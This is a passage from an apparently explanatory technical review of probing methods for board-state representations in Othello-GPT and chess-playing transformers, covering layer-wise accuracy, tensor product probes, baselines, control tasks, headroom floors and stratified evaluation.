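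Karvonen's separate sets of chess probes for White's and Black's moves avoid the problem with colours, because the player to move is constant within each set. They also let the probes use different directions for the two players. That may be useful in chess, where White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, so the two sides aren't interchangeable as they are in Othello. However, using two sets doubles the number of weights to 851,968 per layer, for 13 possible contents on each of 64 squares, and halves the number of positions available to train each set.

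With either the relative encoding or separate probes, the researcher supplies the information about whose turn it is, by choosing the labels or by choosing which probe to apply. The probes could therefore score perfectly on all 64 squares even if the network has no record of the player to move, so the turn needs its own probe.

The researcher also has to identify correctly whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues assigned owners by step number, with Black moving on odd steps and White on even ones, so their labels are wrong after a pass.

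### Accuracy by layer

Probe accuracy at each layer shows how the record of the board develops. In Othello-GPT, probes can identify empty squares early. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe can tell them from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer, after its attention heads have collected the earlier moves. Accuracy on disc colours takes more layers to develop. Assuming that the relative probes' only errors are assigning discs to the wrong player, they misread about 17% of discs after layer 1 and less than 1% after layer 7.

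Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks and found that probe accuracy after the first layer was about the same whether the network had one, four or eight layers. Even the smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, had a top prediction that was legal 94.9% of the time. So a network with a probe accuracy of around 90% made an illegal prediction about once in 20 moves.

In Karvonen's chess networks, probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer network and layer 12 in the 16-layer network. The deeper network took twice as many layers to produce a slightly more accurate board, even though finishing the board earlier would have left more layers for choosing a move. Both peaks are three quarters of the way through, but two networks are too few to establish a rule. Probing the larger network at layer 6 because that layer was best in the smaller one would underestimate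 how well the larger network tracks the board.

Probes for different features can also be most accurate at different layers. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and these reached their best F1, 0.97, one layer before the board probes reached theirs. Karvonen's probes for the players' skill were most accurate at the last layer. Researchers who test many features at one layer will miss some of what the network records, so it is better to choose the layer separately for each feature.

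A fall in accuracy towards the end can have several causes:

- The network may no longer need the information. The last layers prepare the prediction of the next move, and may overwrite the board with it.
- The information may still be there in a form that the probe can't read.
- The probe may depend on a second fact that the network has dropped, while the feature itself is intact.

The nonlinear probes in Othello could be an example of the last of these. Their accuracy falls from 98.3% to 95.4% at layer 8, while the relative linear probes stay at 99.5%, so the network still records which discs belong to the player to move. Predicting a disc's colour also requires information about whose turn it is, which the network doesn't need for choosing a legal move once it has recorded which discs are the mover's. If the last layer weakens the record of whose turn it is, only the colour probes will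 become less accurate. Training a separate probe for the player to move at every layer would test this explanation.

If an earlier layer represented the board correctly, none of these causes means that the network lost track of the game. High accuracy in a late layer also doesn't mean that the network still uses the board representation there. Hazineh and colleagues found near-peak accuracy in the last two layers, but editing the board representation in those layers no longer affected the predicted moves.

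### Tensor product probes

Sixty-four separate probes treat the squares as unrelated, although D4 and D5 are neighbours and "belongs to the opponent" means the same on both. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe that shares weights between squares. It learns a short vector *r* for each square and another short vector *f* for each possible content. A third set of weights, *M*, converts the activations *x* into a small table *B*. The score for content *c* on square *s* is

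score(*s*, *c*) = *r*ₛᵀ *B f*꜀, where *B* = *M*(*x*).

The content with the highest score is the probe's answer for that square. For a given position, all 64 squares use the same *B* and the same three content vectors.

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per content, the probe has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 weights. It reads 99% of squares correctly after layer 7, matching the ordinary linear probes in the same study, and Lee and colleagues note that it uses 58% as many weights. Much of this saving is due to redundancy in the ordinary linear probe, which has one unnecessary sum per square. Without those sums, the ordinary probe would need 65,536 weights, and the tensor product probe has 86% as many.

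If each square gets 64 numbers instead of 52, the probe can treat every square separately and becomes another way of writing the ordinary linear probes. Only the smaller versions test whether the squares share a structure. Lee and colleagues compared the 52-number version with linear probes compressed by a general method, which keeps only the most important directions in their table of weights. At the same size, the compressed probes reached 85%, and they needed about 1.5 times as many weights to reach 99%. This favours the shared structure, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because Lee and colleagues trained the tensor product probe in its small form and compressed the linear probes after training. Linear probes trained under the same size limit might have done better.

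The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which no one gave to the network or the probe. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Part of this relationship comes from the statistics of Othello positions. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, distance explained 24% of the variation, compared with 3% for boards with randomly chosen contents.

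A tensor product probe adds information about how the 64 parts of the record of the board are related, but it doesn't make the record look more complete than a linear probe does. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself stores the board as squares and contents, and they point out that a researcher has to know what structure to look for. Cao and colleagues have since used the same kind of probe to decode the board from Othello-GPT.

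### Results from other language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello experiments to seven language models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When the models were trained on the full set of random games, each one's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Networks other than the one Li and colleagues trained can therefore learn legal moves.

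The evidence about the models' internal records is weaker. Yuan and Søgaard criticized probes, partly because a probe can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared the models with each other. They took two models' final-layer vectors for the same games, looked for a linear conversion from one model's vectors to the other's, and measured the cosine similarity between the converted vectors and the second model's actual vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For GPT-2 and Bart, trained on random games and matched position by position, the similarity was 0.93. It was lower for other pairs, down to 0.74 for LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

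High similarity means that two models record similar information, which need not include the board. Two models that recorded only the number of moves and the last few squares played would also be similar. Yuan and Søgaard made this comparison with models trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, between 24% and 38% of the models' top predictions were illegal, so the models are unlikely to have tracked the board accurately. The study replicates the finding that language models learn to play legal Othello, but it reports no per-square accuracy to compare with Othello-GPT's 99.6%.

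## Finding the score that needs no tracking

A probe that names 75% of Othello squares correctly may be reading a rough record of the board. It may also be using facts that are plain from the list of moves, such as which squares have discs on them. Researchers separate the two with baselines, the scores that a rule or a probe can reach without tracking the game. For the contents of an Othello square, they range from 47% to 80%:

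| Baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "empty" | 47% |
| Give the commonest contents for the square and move number | 61.8% |
| Train a linear probe on an untrained network | 71–73% |
| Work from the moves, but never flip a disc | 80% |

Control tasks are another kind of baseline. They use labels unrelated to the real board to measure how much a probe can learn by itself, so their scores don't belong in the table.

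### Guesses that ignore the moves

After *t* moves, 60 − *t* squares are empty. Othello-GPT receives between 1 and 59 moves, so on average 30 of the 64 squares are empty, and a probe that always predicts "empty" is right 46.9% of the time. Li and colleagues give 52.95% for this guess, which must be its error rate, although they give the error rate as 47% in a footnote.

A better guess uses the square and the move number. Early in a game, for example, a corner is nearly always empty. Nanda and colleagues found the most common contents of each square after each number of moves in 60,000 training games, and always guessed those contents. The guesses were right 61.8% of the time, without using any information about the moves in the game being predicted. The figure is about the same for colours and for the relative encoding, because you can also tell whose turn it is from the move number, except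 after a pass.

In chess, the board never holds more than 32 pieces, so always answering "empty" is right on at least half the squares, and on more as the players exchange pieces.

### Probes on untrained networks

A stricter baseline keeps the probe but replaces the trained network with a copy whose weights are still random. Li and colleagues did this for Othello-GPT, with squares labelled black, white or empty. These are the accuracies at the best layer for each network:

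| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on championship games | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Trained on random games | 79.6% | 98.3% |

The probes on the untrained network do much better than guessing because, as Li and colleagues point out, random weights still pass on some information about the moves. The linear probe's score on that network is almost exactly what it would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colours of the rest. The best linear result, 79.6%, is 33 points above always answering "empty" but only 6 points above the untrained network's score.

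Nanda and colleagues report a very different figure for the same kind of baseline. Their linear probe on an untrained network was right on only 34% to 37% of squares, depending on the layer. A linear probe could score higher by always answering "empty". Neither the labels nor the formula explains the difference, because an empty square is empty in both encodings and both teams used the same formula.

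The baseline probe's 35% is barely above the 33.3% expected from picking one of the three answers at random, so the probe seems to have learned almost nothing. Its training may have failed, or the researchers may have tested it on a network with different random weights from the one it was trained on. The paper describes the baseline in one sentence and doesn't comment on the low score. Neither error would affect the accuracy of the trained network, but anyone who uses 35% as a baseline will overstate what training added. Even the linear colour probe would seem to gain about 45 points.

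The search for a second copy of the board in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* produced a similarly low score, 33%. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ran the same kind of test on small networks trained on simple tracking tasks, such as counting open brackets. After Jiang removed a probe's directions, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy every time. Othello-GPT could be different, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that the 33% comes from a failure in training. Comparing each baseline with the best constant guess would catch all such cases, because a baseline that scores lower has something wrong with it.

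For chess, Karvonen found that probes classified 75.0% of squares correctly on an untrained 8-layer network and 74.7% on an untrained 16-layer one. After training, the figures were 99.1% and 99.6%. So about 75 percentage points of the trained networks' scores can be reached without training the network.

Karvonen's probes for player skill show that this baseline depends on the task. Probes that separated players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 were about 70% accurate on untrained networks and about 90% accurate on trained ones. Probes that predicted the rating itself had an average error of 215 points on an untrained network and 150 on a trained one. Most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, which kept the error small even for poor predictions. The skill probes on untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen could not explain.

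An untrained network is a weak baseline in one respect, because its random weights may scramble the moves so badly that a probe can't make full use of them. A trained network could then score higher just by keeping the moves in a more readable form, without working out any flips.

### Control tasks

A high score can also come from the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model, using 45 possible tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

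For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, it kept that tag in every sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies. Since the labels have no connection with grammar, a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

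selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task but more than 21 points on the control task. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Training on fewer sentences also helped for parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably help.

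Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. The 71.2% comes from a different task, so it isn't a score to beat in the way that 61.8% is for Othello.

### A control task for a board

Hewitt and Liang's method relies on words that recur. A probe can show that it has memorised a label only if the same word appears in both the training and the test data. Othello positions after the opening almost never recur, so a control task for a board has to attach its random labels to something else, which can be called the key:

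1. Choose a part of the input that recurs often, such as the latest move.
2. For each possible key, draw random contents for all 64 squares, with "empty", "player to move" and "opponent" in their real proportions.
3. Give these same random contents to every position with that key.
4. Train and test the probe exactly as on the real board.

The choice of key decides whether the result means anything. The following three versions are illustrations, not published measurements.

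If the key is the complete list of moves, few test positions outside the opening have a key that also occurs in the training data, so no probe can do much better than the 47% it would get by always answering "empty". A linear probe with 99.6% accuracy on the real board would then have a selectivity of about 53, and a nonlinear probe with 98.3% would have about 51. Both selectivities would be high, but neither would measure the probe's ability to memorise.

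If the key is the latest move, the opposite happens. There are only 60 keys, and the activation vector starts as the vector for the latest move, with each layer adding to it. As long as the move remains readable, a linear probe can use the vector's 512 numbers to attach any label to each of the 60 moves. Its control accuracy could reach 100%, which would make its selectivity −0.4. The probe would appear worthless, but looking up 60 labels is far easier than working out flips, so high control accuracy doesn't show whether a linear probe could work out flips.

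The last two moves make a better key, with at most 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs. If the activations hold the two moves separately, a linear probe can only add a score for one move to a score for the other. That gives it about 120 numbers to adjust for each possible answer, far too few to fit 3,540 random labels. A nonlinear probe with 128 hidden units has 65,920 weights for each square and could memorise many more labels. If the control accuracies were, say, 55% for the linear probe and 85% for the nonlinear one, the selectivities would be 44.6 and 13.3. A real network may also compute features that depend on both moves, such as which discs have just flipped, so the linear probe's control accuracy has to be measured.

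The size of the data set limits how many moves a key can include. Ten thousand games contain about 580,000 pairs of consecutive moves, an average of 164 for each possible pair, so nearly every pair in the test games will also occur in training. With three moves, there are 205,320 possible keys and, on average, fewer than three examples of each. Many keys in the test games would not occur in training, so control accuracy would fall for every probe.

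*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in the sequence as the key. Its probes read activations from a language model's written reasoning, and might score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is. One control assigns each position a random label, shared by every activation at that position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position.

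An Othello version of the shuffle would pair each game with the true boards of some other game, move by move. A probe could still learn what boards usually look like after 20 moves, but nothing about the particular game it is given, so it should score no more than about 61.8% on new games. A higher score would mean that test games had leaked into the training data. The shuffle is therefore a good check on the experiment, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise across games.

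Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, ran a control task on a network that plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained probes to detect nine patterns that human players learn, such as the bridge, two pieces that the opponent cannot separate. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, fed the scrambled boards to the network and trained new probes to detect the original patterns. The probes were highly selective for patterns that could win the game at once, and slightly less so for patterns useful only later.

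This control works for patterns but not for the contents of single squares. The Hex network receives the board as input, and a scrambled board still contains every piece, so a probe for one square would only have to read its contents from a new place. Scrambling the names of the squares in Othello transcripts would make nearly all the games illegal, so the network would be processing input unlike anything in its training.

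### Control scores also depend on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and trained the same probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. The nonlinear probe's control accuracy was 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the copy, and the linear probe's was 48.8% and 35.8%. The labels were random in both cases, so the difference must come from how easily a probe can recognise words in the activations.

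The same problem would affect the two-move control. If a late layer of Othello-GPT no longer held the second-to-last move in readable form, control accuracy would drop and selectivity would rise, even for a very powerful probe. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect in ELMo, where linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that words might be easier to recognise in the first layer. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing between probes on one layer than for comparing layers or networks.

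Using control tasks is still standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts them first in a list of six standards for probing studies, and also recommends comparing probes with others trained on random representations. Neither comparison shows how much of the board someone could predict from simple facts about the moves.

### Floors and headroom

Garg measures this directly. The method sets three things before anyone looks at a probe's score: the target *T* that the probe predicts, the full input *I*, and a restricted set of facts *O* that leaves out the computation in question. The floor is the best score that *O* allows, and the ceiling is the best score that *I* allows. For a numerical target, Garg defines the floor as

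floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] ÷ Var(*T*),

which is the share of the variation in *T* that the restricted facts can explain. The ceiling has the same formula with *I* in place of *O*. For a target with separate categories, such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the main result is

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

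Very different scores can mean nearly the same thing when their floors differ. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on data about gene activity in single cells, for how precisely the data determine a gene's activity. The probes scored 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling was 0.97 for both, so the probes recovered 57% and 52% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

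In Othello the ceiling is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board. The floor is harder to settle, so Garg computed three, each using all the facts in the one before:

- The smallest set contains only the square's position and the move number.
- The next adds how far the square is from the latest move, whether it was one of the last four squares played, and by whom.
- The largest adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did so, and how many moves ago.

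The largest set describes a board on which no disc ever flips. After Black opens at C4 in the federation's sample game, this board still has a white disc on D4, where the real one is black. One of its five discs is wrong, and the board misses more flips as the game goes on.

Garg took eight random positions from each of 1,000 random games, which gave 512,000 squares, and divided the games into 60% for fitting, 20% for choosing among methods and 20% for testing. Several kinds of model then learned to predict the contents of a square from each set of facts. The best of them reached the following floors, where the last three columns give the share of the headroom that probes on Othello-GPT recovered:

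| Facts allowed | Floor | Nonlinear probe, colours | Linear probe, colours | Linear probe, relative encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 72% | 33% | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 66% | 68% | 24% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 80% | 45% | −30% | 92% |

The 62% agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by counting, which is reassuring because both figures are based on the same two facts. The highest floor, 80%, comes from recognising the empty squares and naming about 64% of the disc colours correctly. For the relative encoding, it is 81%.

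### What the floors change

The linear probe for colours scored 74%, below the 80% achievable without working out any flips, so it recovered (74 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80) = −30% of the headroom. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network tracks disc colours. The nonlinear probe scored 89% and recovered (89 − 80) ÷ 20 = 45%. With the relative encoding, the linear probe scored 98.6% and recovered 92%, so the activations must contain the effects of most flips.

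Part of the −30% comes from comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear model's floor. The facts record whether the player to move or the opponent placed each disc, and no weighted sum of them can give the disc's colour, for the same reason that a linear probe can't. When Garg allowed only linear models, the floor for colours fell to 76% and the result rose to −7%.

Another of Garg's tests avoids the issue by giving a linear probe the activations and the facts together. For colours, accuracy was 76.8% with the facts alone and 76.7% with both, so the activations added nothing that a linear probe could use. For the relative encoding, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.9%.

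The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably much too low. Garg had about 4,700 training positions for each square, fewer than in the original studies, and says that the results are lower bounds for this reason. Putting the original accuracies into the same formula shows how much this matters:

| Probe | Garg's accuracy | Share of headroom | Original accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
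| Linear, colours | 74.5% | −30% | 79.6% | −2% |
| Nonlinear, colours | 89.2% | 45% | 98.3% | 92% |
| Linear, relative encoding | 98.6% | 92% | 99.6% | 98% |

The original accuracies come from different test games, so the last column is only a rough guide. But with far more training data, the linear colour probe only just reaches the floor, while the nonlinear probe does nearly as well as the relative one. Most of the gap between 45% and 92% seems to come from the amount of data rather than from information missing from the network.

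### How high the floor should be

Garg's highest floor leaves out flips, and Garg notes that a floor that approximated them would be higher. Such a floor might assume, for instance, that a disc changes colour when the opponent plays next to it and already has a disc on the far side. Nobody has measured how well rules like this would do. If they reached 90%, the relative probe's 98.6% would cover 86% of the headroom, falling to 72% if they reached 95%.

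Adding facts to the floor has no natural stopping point, because a floor that applied every flip correctly would score 100% and leave the probe no room to do better. Comparing the probe with the no-flip floor tests whether the activations contain anything about flips. Comparing it with a floor made of local rules would test whether they contain more than those rules can supply, which matters if Othello-GPT is a collection of heuristics, as Lin and colleagues think. Garg recommends choosing the facts before seeing the probe's score and reporting several nested floors where no single choice is obviously right.

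The formula becomes unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling. Garg also examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The wording of the conversations alone predicted these attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy. The best probes were within the floor's margin of error on all four, yet their shares of the headroom ranged from −24% to 27%. In Othello, the list of moves shows whether a square is occupied, so if that is the target, there is no headroom and the formula divides by zero.

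Whole-board accuracy largely avoids the problem. A board reconstructed without flips is entirely right only if every disc shows the colour of the player who placed it. That can happen after two moves, as when White answers C4 with C3 and flips D4 back, but it must be very rare by the middle of the game, because only about 64% of discs match in this way. The floor is then close to zero, so the raw score is nearly the same as the share of headroom.

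A floor also applies only to the kind of positions used to compute it. Suppose a probe classifies 90% of squares correctly both after 10 moves and after 50. Always answering "empty" scores 78% after 10 moves, when 50 squares are empty, and 16% after 50 moves, when 10 are. The probe therefore recovers 54% of the headroom above that simple floor in the early positions and 88% in the late ones.

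## Comparing accuracy in common and rare positions

Suppose a probe classifies every square correctly in 98% of positions but only half the squares in the other 2%. Its per-square accuracy is 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%, the same as that of a probe that misclassifies 1% of squares in every kind of position. To distinguish the two, researchers divide the test set into groups, called strata, and measure accuracy separately in each.

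If a group of positions makes up a share *w* of the test set and the probe has accuracy *a* on it, errors there lower the average accuracy by *w* × (1 − *a*). A probe that misreads every square in 1% of positions therefore loses only one percentage point.

### Choosing and scoring the strata

1. Choose the strata before looking at any results. Someone who checks 20 strata with 95% confidence intervals should expect about one to look unusual by chance.
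2. Count the cases in each stratum, and how many different games they come from.
3. Compute a floor for each stratum, using the same simple facts about the moves throughout.
4. Score the probe in each stratum, and resample whole games to get confidence intervals.

A probe can appear more accurate than it is when a stratum contains few positions. If it makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate extends to about 3/*n*. A perfect score on positions from 30 games is therefore compatible with failures in one game out of ten. Resampling doesn't show this uncertainty, because every resample of an error-free sample is also error-free.

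The games may also be unbalanced. Cao and colleagues took theirs from a public file of 990,623 random Othello games, which is in alphabetical order and stops at a 45-megabyte size limit. The limit cut off many games with one of the four openings, which makes up 10.78% of the file instead of the 25% that the board's symmetry requires. The loading code also shuffles only 10,000 games at a time, so every sample comes from the front of the file, and changing the random seed doesn't produce an independent sample.

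### Time since a square last changed

Li and colleagues grouped squares by how many moves each had been in its current state. For nonlinear probes with a moderate number of hidden units, accuracy was lower just after a change, then rose, and fell again for squares that had not changed for a long time. They plot this as a curve but don't give numerical values. They attribute the low initial accuracy to a short period of uncertainty before the network updates a square, and the later decline to the network losing some of what it recorded.

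The fall at the end of the curve may have a different cause. A disc can only have stayed the same for 40 moves if the game has lasted longer than that, so the discs that have gone longest without changing all come from late positions, where probes do worse anyway. Comparing long-unchanged and recently changed discs at the same move number would separate the two effects.

Cao and colleagues used this kind of matching to study newly flipped discs. They collected 1,000 moves that each flip exactly one disc, with 40 at every move number from 10 to 34, because move number affected their measurements more than any other unwanted factor. For each move, they found another legal move in the same position that leaves that disc alone, and compared a probe's readings after the two moves.

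The probe gives each disc a score for "player to move" and another for "opponent". On average, the difference between these scores was about 14 points higher or lower depending on whether the disc had flipped. If those 14 points are split evenly, the right answer leads by 7 points in each case, and the probe gives it odds of about 1,100 to 1. The network therefore usually registers a single flip at once. There could still be some misses within the average, and single-disc flips in the first 34 moves are probably among the easier cases.

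In the relative encoding, a disc's label switches after every move even if nothing happens to the disc, so strata based on "time since change" have to count changes of colour. If there are no passes, every disc that changed on the latest move belongs to the player who made it, and every disc that last changed one move earlier belongs to the other player. A baseline trained on only one of these strata could therefore score 100% by always giving the same answer. It should be trained on all positions, like the probe, and then scored on each stratum.

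### Move number and layer

Nanda and colleagues found that their linear probes became less accurate near the end of the game. They also compared at which layers the board and the legal moves first appear in the network. For each position, they looked for the first layer at which the probe classified all 64 squares correctly. They then applied the network's final step to each layer's activations to find the first layer at which the highest-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones.

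From about move 30, the network sometimes predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it represented the board correctly, and this became more common as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the discs that make the legal moves legal.

Two explanations have been suggested for why the network may not compute the whole board late in the game. It may not need to, because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Or it may have learned those rules because it has difficulty computing the board. Both could be partly true. The network still uses the board to some extent after move 30, since editing its representation of the board still changes its predictions.

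Some of the late fall in accuracy could also come from wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues counted moves to decide whose turn it was, so their labels are wrong after a pass. Suppose 2% of positions at some late move number have reversed labels, with 50 discs on each board. A probe that reads the true owners perfectly would lose 2% × 50/64, or 1.6 percentage points, of per-square accuracy, and all the mislabelled boards would count as wrong at every layer. Relabelling the positions with an Othello program would show how much of the fall remains.

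Cao and colleagues report a figure of 7.1% for illegal moves at move 58. The caption of their graph describes it as the probability that the next move is illegal, but their appendix defines it as the average chance that a game has included an illegal move by that point, so it isn't the share of probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move 58. If the risk were the same at every move, it would be about 0.13% per move. The cumulative figure would rise even then, so it doesn't show that late moves are riskier.

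When Cao and colleagues let the network play 1,000 games by drawing moves from its own predictions, 115 of the games contained an illegal move. That is more than one would expect from the running total, possibly because it leaves out positions in which a player has to pass.

### Positions after a pass

Garg found that 98.67% of Othello-GPT's predictions were legal right after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. This suggests that the network usually detects a pass, because a network that treated turns as strictly alternating would try to predict a move for the player who had no legal moves.

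Garg doesn't report how many of the 58,992 test positions follow a pass, so it is harder to say how much worse the network does after one. A rate of 98.67% could mean 1 illegal prediction in 75 positions, or 34 in about 2,550, which would be every illegal prediction in the test. If it was 1 in 75, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 0.03% to 7%. This includes the overall rate of 0.06%, so passes might make no difference.

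These figures are for legal moves, so they don't show whether the network's record of the board is also worse after a pass. Testing that requires a probe and at least two groups of positions. The first group contains positions right after a pass, and the second contains all later positions where the number of passes so far is odd, so that counting moves still gives the wrong answer about whose turn it is.

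### Piece type in chess

Karvonen reports F1 scores for each piece type. These are the scores for the 16-layer chess network at layer 12, and for an untrained copy:

| Piece | Player to move | Opponent | Player to move, untrained | Opponent, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.631 | 0.602 |
| Knight | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.499 | 0.473 |
| Bishop | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
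| Rook | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.646 | 0.647 |
| Queen | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| King | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.644 | 0.667 |

All the trained scores are high, but the probes are worse at reading the opponent's rook, queen and king than at reading those of the player to move. Rarity can't explain the gap for the king, because each side always has exactly one. The untrained scores are almost the same for both sides, so they don't explain the gap either. In the 8-layer network, the opponent's score is lower for all six piece types.

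The gap may exist because the opponent has just moved, so the newest change on the board usually involves one of their pieces. If so, the gap should shrink when the comparison includes only pieces that have stayed in place for several moves.

An F1 score for a piece type can also hide poor accuracy in rare positions. Most queens in the test games are the original ones, so the score for queens depends little on positions in which a player has promoted a pawn and has two queens. Walker and Lyons make a similar point about their chess benchmark, suggesting that targeted tests of castling, en passant and promotion could reveal further weaknesses.

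### Championship games and random games

The kind of games a network trains on also affects how well it records the board. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4% of squares in the Othello network trained on championship games, and 1.7% in the one trained on random games. The championship network's probes were most accurate at layer 4 and the random network's at layer 7.

The random network had about 180 times as many training games as the championship network, so this result doesn't show that training on expert games gives a network a poor record of the board. Two other results suggest that the main problem is the amount of data. Karvonen's chess networks, which were trained on plenty of human games, had high accuracy, while the models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on only 20,000 random games predicted many illegal moves. A direct test would be to train a network on about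 112,000 random games and compare it with the championship network.

### Separating rarity from difficulty

A probe can do badly in a rare stratum for three reasons. The network may have had too few similar positions to learn from, the board may be harder to compute there, or the probe may have had too few training examples. The last is the easiest to check, because it only requires training a new probe on extra positions from the stratum. If the new probe does well on games left out of its training, the network did record the board, and the original probe failed to read it.

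To separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, researchers need positions that differ in one but not the other. In random Othello games, almost every complete position after the opening is new, so "rare" has to refer to a smaller pattern, such as a particular line of discs. Researchers could measure difficulty by counting how many times a disc has flipped, or how many earlier flips its current colour depends on.

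The four opening moves in Othello provide a good comparison because they are equivalent by symmetry. Li and colleagues left one of them out of the training games, which made games with that opening rarer but no harder. The rate of illegal predictions was 0.02%, compared with 0.01% when training included all four openings. If the 0.02% is an average over all four openings, and the error rate for the other three stayed at 0.01%, then the rate for the missing opening was about 0.05%. The effect is small either way. But most local patterns in the missing games also occur in games with other openings, so this doesn't show what happens when a pattern is rare.

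Walker and Lyons's random chess games, cut to human lengths, allow a similar comparison. Their four networks with about 17 to 21 million parameters got the complete state right in 99.85% to 99.94% of positions from human games, but in only 92.51% to 98.06% of positions from the random games. The networks output the state directly, so a weak probe can't have caused the drop. Unfamiliar positions probably explain most of it, although random games may also be somewhat harder to track.

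Retraining the network on more games with a rare pattern is the clearest way to tell whether low accuracy on that pattern comes from rarity or difficulty. If accuracy rises to the level of common patterns, the problem was rarity. If accuracy stays low even when the pattern is common, the pattern is difficult for that network.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

If a network worked out the board using many separate rules, each correct most of the time, its errors would concentrate in some positions. Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT works out the colours of discs this way. They looked for individual neurons, the units inside each layer, whose activity matches a simple condition on the board.

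One of these neurons, in the second layer, activates when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent", meaning the player who has just moved.

Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black. This flips B4 and C4, so A4, B4 and C4 are now all black. White moves next, so the correct answer for each of these three squares is "opponent".

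Suppose instead that every disc from B4 to E4 is white and F4 is empty. Black can still play A4 if there is a white disc on A5 and a black one on A6. That move flips A5 but nothing in the row, so B4, C4 and D4 stay white. The neuron is active anyway, and pushes all three squares towards the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues found that when the rule is wrong in this way, the network still gets B4 and C4 right, but takes more layers to do so. If no other rule corrected the error, a probe would show errors on several neighbouring squares at once.

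Several other findings support the idea that the network combines many such rules:

- The probability that a probe gives to a square's contents often goes up and down from layer to layer, as it would if different rules were pushing in different directions.
- There are 1,036 local patterns that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of enemy discs and a friendly disc at the end. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers detect 75.2% of them with an F1 above 0.99, and 90.6% with an F1 above 0.9.
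- Switching off such neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the move they detect by 1.5% on average, and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%.
- Some neurons respond mostly to the move number. This helps because corners and edges are more often playable late in the game, but it could mislead the network when a corner becomes playable early.

Lin and colleagues describe their work as an interim report, and the neurons they found don't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. They also found a more general mechanism for detecting empty squares, which the network used throughout the 50 games they examined. If their account is right, most errors should be about who owns a disc rather than whether a square is occupied.

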